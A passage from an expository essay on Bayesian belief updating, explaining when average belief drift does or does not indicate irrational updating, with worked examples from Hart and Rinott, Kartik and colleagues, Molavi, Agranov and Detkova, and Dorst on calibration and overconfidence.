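| 20 | 0.902 | 0.271 | 0.571 |

The main argument for the second view is that these people are learning, and the more they learn, the more likely a test of zero drift is to reject them. Drift therefore depends on both how wrong the priors were and how strong the evidence was. A drift of 0.04 could come from slightly wrong priors and conclusive evidence, or from badly wrong priors and weak evidence.

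The formula describes people who share a prior and see evidence of the same quality. Pooling different groups can reverse the sign. Suppose half the people start at 0.2 on claims of which 40% are true, and their evidence has a separation of 0.1. The other half start at 0.8 on claims of which 70% are true, with a separation of 0.9. The first group rises by 0.02 and the second falls by 0.09. Overall, the average prior is 0.5 and 55% of the claims are true, yet the average belief falls by 0.035. Both groups moved towards the truth, but the group that was too confident had much better evidence. A researcher who wants to know whether drift points the right way has to sort people by prior first, and by evidence if he can. (Whether their priors are calibrated across many claims is a separate matter.)

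### Claims that can be true in more than one way

A yes-or-no claim often covers several possibilities, and the believer may be wrong about which of them is likely. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, α, β and γ. An asset is good in states β and γ, so the market's prior that it is good is 2/3. A favourable report has probability 3/8 in state α, 3/4 in β and 1/2 in γ. A favourable report raises the market's belief that the asset is good to 10/13, or 0.769, while an unfavourable report lowers it to 6/11, or 0.545.

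A trader who knows only that the asset is good expects a favourable report with probability 5/8, halfway between the figures for β and γ, so he expects the market's belief to rise to 0.685 on average. A trader who knows that the state is γ expects a favourable report with probability only 1/2, so he expects the market's belief to fall slightly on average, to 0.657. The first trader buys and the second sells, although both know that the asset is good and the market interprets every report correctly.

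Belief in a false claim can likewise rise. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, 0.6 or 0.7, and someone considers these equally likely. If the true probability is 0.7, one toss will on average raise her belief in 0.6 from 0.333 to 0.36, because the toss counts mainly against 0.2. With enough tosses she will tell 0.6 from 0.7, and her belief in 0.6 will fall towards zero. In a longer paper with the same main title, *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott show that expected belief in a false hypothesis can go down and up many times before it finally declines, even for ordinary coin tosses, but that in some standard cases, such as coin tosses with a uniform prior, it has at most one peak.

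Neither example contradicts the theorem, which compares the believer's prior with an average over all the ways the claim could be true, weighted by her own probabilities. But that weighting limits what a researcher can conclude. If the claims in his study tend to be true in ways that people thought unlikely, their estimates of how often a true claim produces a favourable signal will be wrong too. They can know exactly how likely each signal is in each state and still have the wrong likelihoods for the claim itself.

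### Quantities with several possible values

Many surveys ask people to estimate a quantity, such as next year's wage, and researchers track the average estimate. The theorem of Kartik and colleagues about people with different priors covers such estimates as well as yes-or-no claims. In it, Anne and Bob start with different means but agree about the likelihoods. Anne expects evidence to move Bob's mean toward her own prior mean but not past it, and she expects more informative evidence to move it closer. One source is more informative than another if adding noise to its signals can reproduce the other's signals.

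A common case shows why. With many standard models of measurement, a person's new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the signal:

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × signal

The weight α is larger when the signal is more precise. Anne expects the signal to equal her mean on average, so she expects Bob's mean to move to (1 − α) times his current mean plus α times hers. For a yes-or-no claim, the drift formula has the same form, with separation in place of α and the true rate q in place of Anne's prior.

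When the quantity can take more than two values, the theorem needs two conditions. First, if Bob has the higher mean, the ratio of his prior probability to Anne's must never fall as the value rises. This rules out cases where Bob thinks both extremes are more likely than Anne does. Second, it must be possible to rank the signals from low to high so that, for any two values, a higher signal never favours the lower value more than a lower signal would. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property.

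The parts of the theorem need different conditions. The claim that Bob's mean moves towards Anne's needs the condition on evidence and a weaker condition on the priors: Bob must give the quantity at least as high a chance as Anne does of exceeding any threshold. The ratio condition on priors is enough to ensure that Bob's mean doesn't pass Anne's, whatever the evidence. The claim that better evidence moves him further needs both the ratio condition and a better source that has the monotone property. For a yes-or-no claim, both conditions always hold, and the theorem is equivalent to Francetich and Kreps's.

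The condition on evidence is easy to break. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) give an abstract example in *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior*, restated here in terms of rainfall. Suppose next season's rain will be low (1), normal (2) or high (3). Anne is certain that it will be low. Bob rules out low and thinks normal and high equally likely, so his mean is 2.5. A forecaster who is always right says only whether the season will be "normal" or "unusual". Anne is sure that the forecaster will say "unusual", which will lead Bob to conclude that rain will be high and raise his mean to 3. So Anne expects perfectly accurate evidence to move Bob's mean further from hers.

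The result holds even if nobody is certain. Suppose Anne gives low rain a probability of 0.98 and the other two outcomes 0.01 each, while Bob gives low rain 0.01 and the others 0.495 each. Bob's mean starts at 2.485, and Anne expects it to rise to about 2.95. If rain is low, his mean will have moved away from the truth even though he understood the forecast perfectly. But his probability of low rain will have risen from 0.01 to about 0.02, as Francetich and Kreps's theorem requires. A researcher can therefore draw safer conclusions from the probability of a particular outcome than from an average estimate.

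A corollary of the theorem is that, under the same two conditions, Anne and Bob both expect more informative evidence to leave their means closer together, though a particular signal may push them apart. If Anne starts at 0.1 on a yes-or-no claim and Bob starts at 0.01, a favourable signal of 70% accuracy moves her to 0.206 and him to 0.023. The gap between them roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.183. An unfavourable signal would cut it to 0.041, and both think that signal is more likely.

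### When the likelihoods are wrong

All of these theorems assume correct likelihoods, but the priors can be wrong by any amount as long as they don't rule out the truth. Francetich and Kreps state that their decision-maker has a full and accurate set of likelihoods, and Kartik and colleagues give Anne and Bob the same known source.

The group with a prior of 0.3, again judging claims of which 60% are true, still thinks the signal is 70% accurate. If the source is more cautious than they realise, it might give a favourable signal for only 40% of true claims, along with the usual 30% of false ones. Favourable signals would then make up 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 36% of all signals, rather than the 42% the group expected, and its average belief would fall to about 0.279. The signal is still somewhat informative, because a favourable one is more likely when the claim is true. But people count the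 missing favourable signals as evidence against the claims, which moves their average belief away from the true rate of 0.6.

People who overestimate the accuracy of a signal can also overshoot the truth on average. Suppose signals are 70% accurate but people believe they are 90% accurate. With a prior of 0.3, they move to 0.794 after a favourable signal and 0.045 after an unfavourable one. If 35% of the claims are true, 44% of the signals will be favourable, and the average belief will rise from 0.3 to about 0.375, which is two and a half points above the true rate.

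This makes the second view partly testable. If people with the same prior drift away from the true rate or past it by more than chance would explain, they either had incorrect likelihoods or did not follow Bayes' rule. The direction of drift may therefore also help to detect manipulation. Drift towards the true rate that stops short of it is much weaker evidence that people learned correctly, because people who make mistakes often move the right way too. For example, some people might go to 0.6 after a favourable signal when Bayes' rule gives 0.5. With a true rate of 0.6, honest signals will raise their average belief from 0.3 to 0.395. They move towards the truth and stop well short of it, just as good learners would. Only the size of the drift, more than twice the correct 0.041, reveals their mistake. To know the correct figure, a researcher needs the separation of the evidence, which he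 can calculate in a laboratory but usually can't for news about elections or wages.

### Whether people foresee drift in others

If drift is a normal result of learning, people might expect to see it in those who disagree with them. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested this with Americans recruited online. They used twelve factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as human hair. In the main part of the experiment, 202 people gave their own probability that a statement was true and then saw the probability that a group of earlier participants had given it. They learned that each member of the group had received a signal that was either 65% or 90% accurate, but not what the signals were. They then predicted the group's average posterior, and a good prediction raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

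When a participant's prior was within five points of the group's, she should in theory have expected no drift. Predictions came close to this. The average predicted change did not differ significantly from zero with the weaker signal, which was 65% accurate, and was about five points with the stronger one, which was 90% accurate. When the priors differed, participants expected the group to move towards their own view. The predicted posterior was on average 12 points closer to the participant's prior than the group's prior had been with the weaker signal, and 17 points closer with the stronger one.

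People seem to have the basic idea but little sense of how much the quality of evidence matters. For the group priors in the experiment, the drift formula implies that a 65% signal could bring Bayesians at most about 5 points closer to the participant's view, even if she was certain, while a 90% signal could bring them up to 43 points closer. Participants expected far too much movement from the weak signal and hardly any more from the strong one. The difference between the two signals was large only when the priors were more than 40 points apart. For the three politically sensitive statements, such as one about spending on foreign aid, the signal's accuracy made essentially no difference.

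Agranov and Detkova attribute most of this to how people think others respond to a signal. In a separate treatment, 198 participants saw both the other person's prior and the signal. They expected posteriors to stay much closer to the middle than Bayes' rule implies, and closer than the actual posteriors did. For every ten-point rise in the Bayesian posterior, actual posteriors rose by about six points and predicted ones by about four. Participants also seem to have judged which signals were likely by mixing their own prior with the other person's, whereas a Bayesian would use only her own. Some of the movement they predicted may have a simpler explanation than the theory suggests. A person who starts from her own answer and adjusts it a little towards the group's would also predict that the group will move closer to her, and would pay little attention to the signal's accuracy.

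The experiment also casts doubt on answers of 0% and 100%. A Bayesian who is certain has no uncertainty to remove, so her belief should never drift, whatever evidence she sees. Yet when participants who had reported complete certainty received a signal that contradicted them, their median confidence in their original answer fell to 80% and the average fell to 63%.

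## The view that drift alone cannot rule out Bayesian updating

Augenblick and Rabin assume that people have correct priors, and the theorems about learning assume that they have correct likelihoods. A researcher with survey data usually has evidence for neither assumption. The researcher knows what people believed before and after some news, but not how likely they had thought the news was or what they took it to mean. Molavi finds that Bayesian updating implies almost nothing when a researcher knows this little. If everyone starts with the same prior on a yes-or-no claim, and that prior is not 0 or 1, they can end up with any posteriors and still be Bayesian.

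### What the analyst knows

The theorem concerns an analyst with better data than any real survey provides. A very large number of people consider one claim, which is either true or false throughout. They share a prior, each receives a separate signal drawn with the same probabilities, and they all interpret signals in the same way. The analyst sees everyone's beliefs without error and knows how often each signal occurs, but doesn't know people's subjective distribution over signals.

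Molavi counts the group as Bayesian if the analyst can find a subjective distribution that would explain what he sees. The distribution must give the claim the prior that people reported, produce their reported posteriors through Bayes' rule, and give positive probability to every signal that actually appears. Without the last requirement, the analyst could explain any posterior by supposing that people had thought the signal impossible, because Bayes' rule does not define a posterior in that case.

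None of these requirements makes people's probabilities for the signals match the real frequencies.

### A signal that never came

In Molavi's example, everyone initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5. A quarter of them rise to 0.8 and the rest become certain that the claim is true, so nobody's belief falls. The average posterior is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.95, a drift of 0.45.

This would violate the martingale property if people had thought these were the only two signals they could receive, but they may have thought a third was possible. Suppose the claim is that a bridge is sound, and each person reads a separate inspector's report. A reader assigns the claim a probability of 0.8 after a clean visual check and 1 after a clean load test, and would have assigned it 0 after a report of a crack. The table gives one subjective distribution over these signals that satisfies the martingale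 property.

| | Clean visual check | Clean load test | Crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is sound | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bridge is not sound | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, as the prior requires. After a clean visual check, Bayes' rule gives 0.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.8, and after a clean load test it gives 1. So everyone updated correctly. They had given a probability of 0.4375 to an inspector finding a crack, and no inspector found one.

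Other figures would work too. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 can give a probability of at most 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 to reaching 0.8 or more, because otherwise her average posterior would be above 0.5. She must therefore have given the missing signal a probability between 0.375 and 1, and any value in that range is possible.

If the bridge is sound, nobody should see a crack, so a whole group could plausibly have expected something that never happened. The table does make them slightly wrong about sound bridges, since it implies that the two clean reports are equally common when three-quarters of people received the load test. This error disappears if they believe, correctly, that a sound bridge produces a clean visual check a quarter of the time and a clean load test otherwise, and also believe that an unsound one produces a clean visual check one time in sixteen and a crack otherwise. Their posteriors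 are again 0.8 and 1, and they give a crack a probability of 0.469 before the inspection. They know how often a sound bridge produces each report, but not that this bridge is sound.

With these figures, the expected posterior is 0.95 if the bridge is sound and 0.05 if it is not, so the separation of the evidence is 0.9. The drift formula for honest learning gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45, which matches the example. Molavi would still call the group misspecified, because the comparison is with the signals this particular bridge can produce. In a study of a single claim, people can therefore be misspecified merely because they did not know the answer beforehand.

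### Why an explanation always exists

Molavi's proof shows how to construct the missing signal. It starts with a number, c, large enough that c times the prior is at least the average posterior, both when the claim is true and when it is false. In the example, the average posterior is 0.95 for "true" and 0.05 for "false", and the prior is 0.5 for each, so c can be 1.9.

The recipe then divides the real frequency of each signal by c. The signal that leads to 0.8 gets 0.25 ÷ 1.9 = 0.132, and the signal that leads to certainty gets 0.75 ÷ 1.9 = 0.395. That leaves a probability of 0.474, which goes to a signal that never arrives. The posterior after the missing signal has to bring the average back to the prior:

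posterior after the missing signal = (c × prior − average posterior) ÷ (c − 1)

In this example, the posterior after the missing signal is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ 0.9 = 0. The believer's own average posterior is then 0.132 × 0.8 + 0.395 × 1 + 0.474 × 0 = 0.5, as the martingale property requires. The choice of c ensures that the formula never gives a negative probability. If the average posterior already equals the prior, c can be 1 and the recipe needs no missing signal.

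With finitely many possibilities, a suitable c exists unless someone's posterior gives positive probability to a possibility that their prior excluded. Bayes' rule forbids only this kind of change. It multiplies each prior probability by some number, so a probability of zero stays zero.

People sometimes break even this rule. Participants in Agranov and Detkova's experiment did so when they moved away from complete certainty. But some of them may have rounded 99.5% up to 100%, and the theorem allows any posterior after a prior of 99.5%.

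### The prior as a mixture

A 2025 version of the theorem has a condition that is easier to picture. Molavi shows that beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating if the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that it is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution:

prior = share × average posterior + (1 − share) × another distribution

In the bridge example, the prior is a weighted average: 0.5 = 0.526 × 0.95 + 0.474 × 0. The average posterior (0.95) is what people believe on average after the signals that do arrive. The other distribution (0) is what they would have believed after the signal that didn't arrive, and its weight (0.474) is the probability they gave that signal. If they are right about how often signals occur, the average posterior equals the prior, and the condition reduces to Bayes plausibility.

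The grain condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary, while a variant based on dividing the possibilities into groups is both. Molavi reports that the condition puts essentially no restrictions on people's posteriors when the set of possibilities is finite or the quantity has a fixed range, as a percentage does, provided the prior covers every possibility.

For quantities with no upper or lower limit, the condition still rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior, meaning that they give far more probability to extreme values. Suppose a group's prior for some quantity is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its average posterior is a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. The average posterior gives values near 4 about 200 times as much weight as the prior did, and values near 6 about 365,000 times as much. This ratio grows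 without limit as the values become more extreme, so the prior cannot contain even a tiny share of the average posterior.

Few surveys could detect this. The wage survey that Brown and Chan used divides wages into ranges, so it has a finite number of possibilities. Unless people gave probability to a range they had previously ruled out, even the large changes in their expectations would be Bayesian under some set of beliefs about job offers.

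### A condition in between

In 2016 Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv published a condition that is weaker than Bayes plausibility but stronger than the grain condition. Under this condition, people can be wrong about how often each signal occurs, but they can't expect signals that never occur. Molavi extends Shmaya and Yariv's result to more general settings and shows that it differs from the main theorem because of this restriction.

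If people expect only the signals that occur, their prior must be a weighted average of the observed posteriors, though the weights need not match the signals' real frequencies. For a yes-or-no claim, either some people's beliefs must rise and others' fall, or nobody's beliefs can change. The readers of the bridge reports fail this test because both of their posteriors are above 0.5, so no weighted average of them can equal the prior of 0.5.

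| What people may believe about signals | What the analyst must find | Yes-or-no claim, prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The right frequency for every signal | The average posterior equals the prior (Bayes plausibility) | The average posterior is 0.5 |
| Wrong frequencies, but only for signals that occur | Some positive weights on the observed posteriors average them to the prior (Shmaya and Yariv) | Some people rise and others fall, or nobody moves |
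| Wrong frequencies, and signals that never occur | The prior is a mixture containing the average posterior | Any posteriors will do |

Many people who fail Bayes plausibility still satisfy Shmaya and Yariv's condition. One is the believer who overreacts only to favourable signals, moving from 0.3 to 0.6 after those and to 0.155 after unfavourable ones. Favourable signals appear 42% of the time, but if she had expected them only 32.6% of the time, her expected belief after a signal would be 0.326 × 0.6 + 0.674 × 0.155 = 0.3, the same as her starting belief. She behaves like a Bayesian who gives the favourable signal a probability of 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false, when the real figures are 0.7 and 0.3. An analyst who sees only her beliefs cannot tell whether she misjudged these probabilities or updated incorrectly.

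The condition also rejects some people it shouldn't. When an election result comes out, everyone who had given the winner an even chance becomes certain that she won. All their beliefs rise, so the condition fails, although no one has made a mistake. The data contain no falling beliefs because the other candidate did not win. Whenever a whole group receives the same signal, the signals it could have received instead are missing from the data, so a researcher who forbids missing signals will often reject people who have made no mistake.

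### Doubts about the source

People can also misjudge how often signals occur because they don't trust whoever supplies them. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* describes someone who hears how reliable a source is but suspects that her signals may come from a different one. A text message from an acquaintance who asks for money may be genuine, but it may also be a scam, and a scammer asks for money whether or not the acquaintance needs it. She applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the two sources:

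assumed chance of a signal = trust × stated chance + (1 − trust) × chance under the suspected source

Suppose she has a prior of 0.3 for each of many claims, and 30% of them are true, so her prior is correct. The source is honest and, as it states, gives a favourable signal for 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But she thinks there is a 20% chance that the signals come from a promoter who always gives a favourable signal. She therefore puts the chance of a favourable signal at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44 if it is false.

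A favourable signal now raises her belief only to 0.425, when someone with complete trust would reach 0.5. An unfavourable signal lowers it to 0.155, just as it would with complete trust, because the promoter would never have sent it. She expects favourable signals 53.6% of the time but gets them 42% of the time, so her average posterior is

0.42 × 0.425 + 0.58 × 0.155 = 0.269

This is a drift of −0.031, away from the true rate of 0.3. The test is open to this sort of error even when priors are correct and the source is honest. If a fifth of the signals really did come from a promoter, as she suspects, favourable signals would appear 53.6% of the time and the drift would be zero.

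The drift depends as much on what she suspects as on how strongly she suspects it. If she instead thought there was a 20% chance that the signals were coin tosses, the drift would be less than half a percentage point, because she would discount good and bad news alike. Suspecting that the source is biased leads to more drift, because she discounts only the news that the source would want her to hear.

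This explanation is easier to test than an arbitrary missing signal. If someone trusts the source completely, only the ratio between a signal's two likelihoods affects their posterior. Suppose the source states that favourable signals are rare, appearing for 7% of true claims and 3% of false ones. The ratio is still seven to three, so a trusting Bayesian with a prior of 0.3 again moves to 0.5. The suspicious believer moves only to about 0.33, because a favourable signal is now much more likely to have come from the promoter.

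*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* proves that if people violate this one property but keep the other listed properties of Bayesian updating, they must be updating on such a mixture. The several prominent non-Bayesian rules it compares, including ones that give signals too much or too little weight, all keep the property. A researcher can therefore distinguish distrust from those kinds of bad updating by varying how rare a signal is while holding the ratio fixed. This method assumes that a person's trust does not depend on what the source states. That assumption may fail if, for example, an implausibly precise claim of accuracy makes her more suspicious.

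Some evidence suggests that distrust is common even in laboratories. The paper cites a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information structure (how likely each signal was in each state).

### Where the freedom comes from

Molavi separates the assumption that produces the theorem's result from those that strengthen it. The theorem assumes that people are alike, and that the analyst sees their beliefs perfectly and knows how often each signal occurs. Each of these assumptions makes it easier to detect a group that isn't Bayesian. If people differed, for example, one person's response to a signal would not show how another would have responded, and the analyst would have more ways to explain what he saw. Relaxing these assumptions can only make more behaviour consistent with Bayesian updating.

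The view is permissive because it leaves the subjective distribution unrestricted. The analyst does not observe what people believed about the signals, so he may assume any beliefs that fit the data. Molavi defends this by appeal to Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice treats probabilities as purely subjective. On this view, people are rational if they update properly, whatever their initial beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin count a reasonable prior as part of rationality, so they would reject this premise but not the proof.

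### The objection that it fits anything

An obvious objection is that a theory doesn't explain the data if it would fit any data. Suppose a group starts at 0.5 on a true claim and everyone falls to about 0.05 after an honest investigation. By the theorem, their updating could still be Bayesian. They need only have believed that the investigation had a 95% chance of producing conclusive proof if the claim were true, and no chance if it were false. When no proof appears, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of about 0.05. They may have believed this, but the fit with their posteriors is no evidence that they did.

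*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* makes a similar point against the literature to which Molavi's theorem belongs. It argues for limits on "the analyst's ability to explain away observed violations" of a standard model, and calls for a plausible reason why people would hold the beliefs that the explanation needs. Distrust of a source is one such reason, and it has further consequences that a researcher can check.

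The complaint is right about Bayesian updating as an explanation of what people do, because if any subjective distribution is allowed, saying that people are Bayesian predicts almost nothing about their posteriors. But the complaint doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't imply that people are Bayesian. The theorem shows that anyone who infers bad reasoning from drift is also assuming something about what people expected, and a critic is entitled to ask for evidence of that assumption. The same applies to anyone who infers good reasoning from the absence of drift.

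The assumption is easier to defend when the same drift appears in many unrelated claims. In the bridge example, people thought a sound bridge would never show a crack, so they gave a probability of at least one half to none of a thousand reports mentioning one, and they had no reason to be astonished when none did. But suppose one person considers twenty unrelated claims, starts at 0.5 on each, and rises to at least 0.8 on all of them. A Bayesian can give each rise a probability of at most 0.625, so if she regarded the claims as independent, she gave the whole record a probability of at most 0.625 to the twentieth power, or about one in 12,000. Under the theorem, she could still be Bayesian, but her record is very surprising by her own standards. If she keeps getting such records without revising her view of the signals, that view becomes hard to call reasonable.

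Researchers can also remove this freedom in a laboratory by choosing the signals and telling participants how accurate each one is. This makes it harder to explain the loss of certainty in Agranov and Detkova's experiment as Bayesian updating. Someone who rounded 99.5% up to 100% should fall only to about 95.7% after a contradictory signal of 90% accuracy, the strongest that the experiment used, but the median confidence of participants who lost their certainty fell to 80%. However, Hu's result suggests that many people don't believe the accuracy they are told, so a good design also needs to check whether participants trust it.

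Outside the laboratory, the simplest remedy is to ask people what they expect before the news arrives. If people about to read the bridge reports are Bayesian and will move only to 0.8 or 1 after a clean report, they must give a probability of more than 37.5% to some other report. If they say that a crack or any other result is very unlikely, no subjective distribution can fit both that answer and their later beliefs. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out which combinations of forecasts and updating rules a Bayesian with a wrong model could have.

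## Which priors must be calibrated, and across what

Asking people what news they expect shows whether their forecasts fit the way they update, but not whether the forecasts are accurate. Judging people's reasoning from drift also requires some accuracy, which researchers usually get by assuming that people have "correct priors". This phrase can mean at least four things, and a test that is sound under one meaning may be unsound under another.

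### Four things "correct priors" can mean

In the most demanding sense of calibration, each person's subjective distribution is the true distribution. Someone about to watch two tosses of a fair coin can meet this standard, because she can know both the chance of two heads and how the first toss will change it. Augenblick and Rabin mostly mean something like this. The standard also makes sense for an election, if we think of it as having a real chance of going either way. But it makes little sense for a settled fact, such as what rhino horn is made of, because the objective probability of any answer is 0 or 1, and nobody who is unsure has the right one.

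A weaker meaning is calibration at every level of probability. Of the claims to which a person assigns 70%, 70% are true, and likewise for 20%, 50% and so on. Because this describes a collection of claims, it can apply even when the truth of each claim is already settled. It also doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose half the claims in a quiz come from a book in which 90% of the statements are true, half come from a book in which 10% are, and a reader can't tell which book a claim came from. If she assigns 50% to every claim, she is perfectly calibrated, because half the claims in the quiz are true.

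Average calibration is a still weaker condition, requiring only that the average prior equal the share of claims that are true. Suppose someone gives 80% to claims that are true 86% of the time, and 20% to as many claims that are true 14% of the time. Her average prior is 50% and half the claims are true, so she is calibrated on average but wrong at both levels. Researchers can create average calibration by asking about both every claim and its negation. If each person's two answers add up to 100%, the average belief is 50% both before and after the evidence, so the drift is zero however badly people reason.

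The last meaning is correct likelihoods, which are separate from calibration. The group that assigned a prior of 0.3 to claims that were true 60% of the time had correct likelihoods but a miscalibrated prior. The woman who suspected that a promoter was sending her signals had incorrect likelihoods, and her beliefs drifted too, even though her prior was calibrated.

Likelihoods also have to cover which evidence turns up. Return to the quiz, and suppose that the evidence about claims from the reliable book has a separation of 0.9, while the evidence about claims from the unreliable one has a separation of 0.1. By the drift identity, the reader's average belief rises by

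½ × (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.9 + ½ × (0.1 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.16

She was calibrated, and she judged the content of each piece of evidence correctly. But she didn't notice that strong evidence mostly came with true claims, so its arrival alone was a sign that the claim was true.

The table shows what each test or result needs.

| Test or result | What it needs from priors | Correct likelihoods? |
|---|---|---|
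| Average drift should be zero | Average calibration if the evidence has the same separation at every prior; otherwise calibration at every level | Yes |
| Movement should equal uncertainty reduction | Calibration at every level | Yes |
| The regression slope should be zero | Calibration at every level, or errors that cause the same drift at every level | Yes |
| Belief in a true claim should rise on average | Only that the prior doesn't rule the claim out | Yes |
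| Almost any posteriors can be Bayesian (Molavi) | Only that the prior covers every possibility | No |

None of these assumptions requires each person to have the true distribution, though someone who has it will satisfy them over a long run of independent claims.

Calibration also has to hold for each person or group the researcher wants to judge. Suppose two people each give 80% to the same number of claims, and the overconfident one is right on 70% of hers while the underconfident one is right on 90% of his. Together they are calibrated, and if they see equally good evidence, their combined drift will be zero. But her beliefs will fall on average and his will rise, so a researcher who tests them separately may wrongly conclude that neither is Bayesian.

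### One claim and a thousand people

Suppose a thousand experts each give a claim a probability of 0.7. Over their careers, 70% of the claims they rated this way have turned out to be true. Each now receives a separate signal that is 70% accurate, which raises her probability to 0.845 if it is favourable and lowers it to 0.5 if it isn't. If the claim is true, their average posterior will be about 0.741. If it is false, it will be about 0.603.

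Across many such claims, a rise of 4.1 points on 70% of them cancels a fall of 9.7 points on the other 30%, so the average change is about zero. But this study has only one claim, so the researcher will see either the rise or the fall.

Adding participants makes the researcher more likely to wrongly reject Bayesian updating. With ten experts, the standard error of the average is about five points, and the drift would usually be attributed to chance. With a thousand, the standard error is half a point, so the drift is about eight standard errors if the claim is true and about nineteen if it is false. The researcher will almost certainly reject Bayesian updating in either case, because the sample contains a thousand draws of the signals but only one draw of whether the claim is true.

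Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, describes an extreme case in which someone draws one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, an onlooker should be 60% confident that any particular toss will land heads. But either all ten will or none will, so everyone can tell in advance that the onlooker's rational 60% won't match the proportion of heads. Fixing the mismatch would require drawing more coins, since even a thousand tosses of the same coin would all land the same way.

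In a study of one true claim, people could satisfy the martingale test only if their prior were 1, in which case they would have nothing to learn. As in the bridge example, Molavi would compare the signals people expect with those that this particular claim can produce. The experts expect favourable signals 58% of the time, but if the claim is true, such signals occur 70% of the time.

Having a few claims instead of one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the thousand experts judge twenty claims, with fifty experts per claim, and again have priors of 0.7 and signals of 70% accuracy. A researcher who treats the answers as a thousand independent observations will calculate a standard error of about 0.54 points. The true standard error is about 1.5 points, because the share of true claims among twenty can easily be 60% or 80%. A test set to reject good Bayesians 5% of the time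 will therefore reject them nearly half the time. The researcher can correct this by calculating standard errors that treat each claim, rather than each answer, as the independent unit. Counted this way, the 593,218 forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin studied contain at most 291 independent outcomes.

### Errors that claims share

A study may contain less independent evidence than even its number of claims suggests. Dorst describes a woman who is wrong about most of her geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. If she gets one question wrong, she is more likely to get the next one wrong. She may have trusted the book reasonably, and her confidence may be about right over many subjects and textbooks, but a geography quiz only tests what she learned from one book.

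A standard formula in survey statistics gives the cost of such links. If a study has m claims with the same prior, and the correlation between the truth of any two of them is r, they are worth

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent claims. With a hundred claims and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. A thousand claims would still be worth fewer than ten. Forecasts about prices, jobs and elections in the same year probably share errors of this kind, since one unexpected recession would make many of them wrong in the same direction.

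### Choosing claims by their answers

A researcher who studies how people give up false beliefs will naturally choose claims he knows to be false. None of the claims in his study are true, so the drift identity gives

drift = −prior × separation

The probabilities of the experts who start at 0.7 will fall by about 9.7 points on average, however well calibrated those experts are over their careers, because the researcher has removed the true claims, where rises would have offset these falls.

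Dorst explains why this matters in terms of what he calls deference. Suppose a researcher learns only that a rational person is 80% confident in some answer. If the researcher knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, he should also be 80% confident in it, and so should expect about 80% of such answers to be right. But if he knows the questions are tricky, he should expect fewer to be right, even though her confidence was reasonable given what she knew.

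What a researcher knows about the questions can determine whether a result is evidence for or against overconfidence. In one of Dorst's examples, somebody is 80% confident in each of fifty answers, and 70% of them are right. The researcher starts out giving equal probability to every whole-number percentage from 60% to 99% for how confident she should have been on average. If he has no inside knowledge about the questions, the result raises his probability that she was substantially overconfident (that she should have been less than 75% confident) from 37.5% to 78%. If he knows that rational people would get ten percentage points fewer of the questions right than they expect, the same result lowers it to 22%.

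Researchers can also select by accident, after they have collected the data. Dorst asked 199 Americans which of two cities had the larger population and how confident they were. Each answered twenty questions drawn at random from the 190 possible pairs of the twenty largest American cities. He then split the questions by how many people got them right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers that were right |
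|---|---|---|
| Easy (more than 75% right) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard (less than 75% right) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

If he had then told everyone the correct answers, people's confidence in their own guesses would have fallen by 30 points on the hard questions and risen by 7 on the easy ones. Neither change would have been evidence of how they updated, because they would only have been accepting the answers he gave them.

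Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. Dorst shows that even a rational person would display some of it, though many psychologists have taken it as a sign of irrationality. He simulated someone who knows each coin's exact bias and guesses how it will land. Over all the simulated tests, she was perfectly calibrated. On tests where she got only 60% right, her average confidence was 72.7%, and where she got 90% right, it was 77%. A low score usually involves both hard-to-predict coins and bad luck, and she could adjust her confidence only for the coins.

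The real participants' confidence tracked their accuracy less closely than this ideal guesser's did. Dorst could match their answers only by adding large random errors to the simulated confidence, with a standard deviation of 30 points, or by assuming that some people had more misleading evidence than others. The second explanation fits the shared errors described above, but he thought of it after seeing the data and says readers should discount it accordingly. His results don't rule out overconfidence, but they show that perfect calibration is too strict a benchmark once a researcher has sorted questions by how people did on them.

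### Selecting on what people already know

Not all selection is harmful. In *Overconfidence?*, Benoît and Dubra (2007) use an example about driving to examine the common finding that most people rank themselves above average. Equal numbers of drivers have low, medium and high skill, and their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows her own skill at first. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident, and by Bayes' rule each of them should assign probability 5/9 to having high skill, 1/3 to medium and 1/9 to low. So 60% of drivers reasonably rank themselves above average. The rest know that they can't be highly skilled, so the average probability of high skill across all drivers is 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/3, which is correct.

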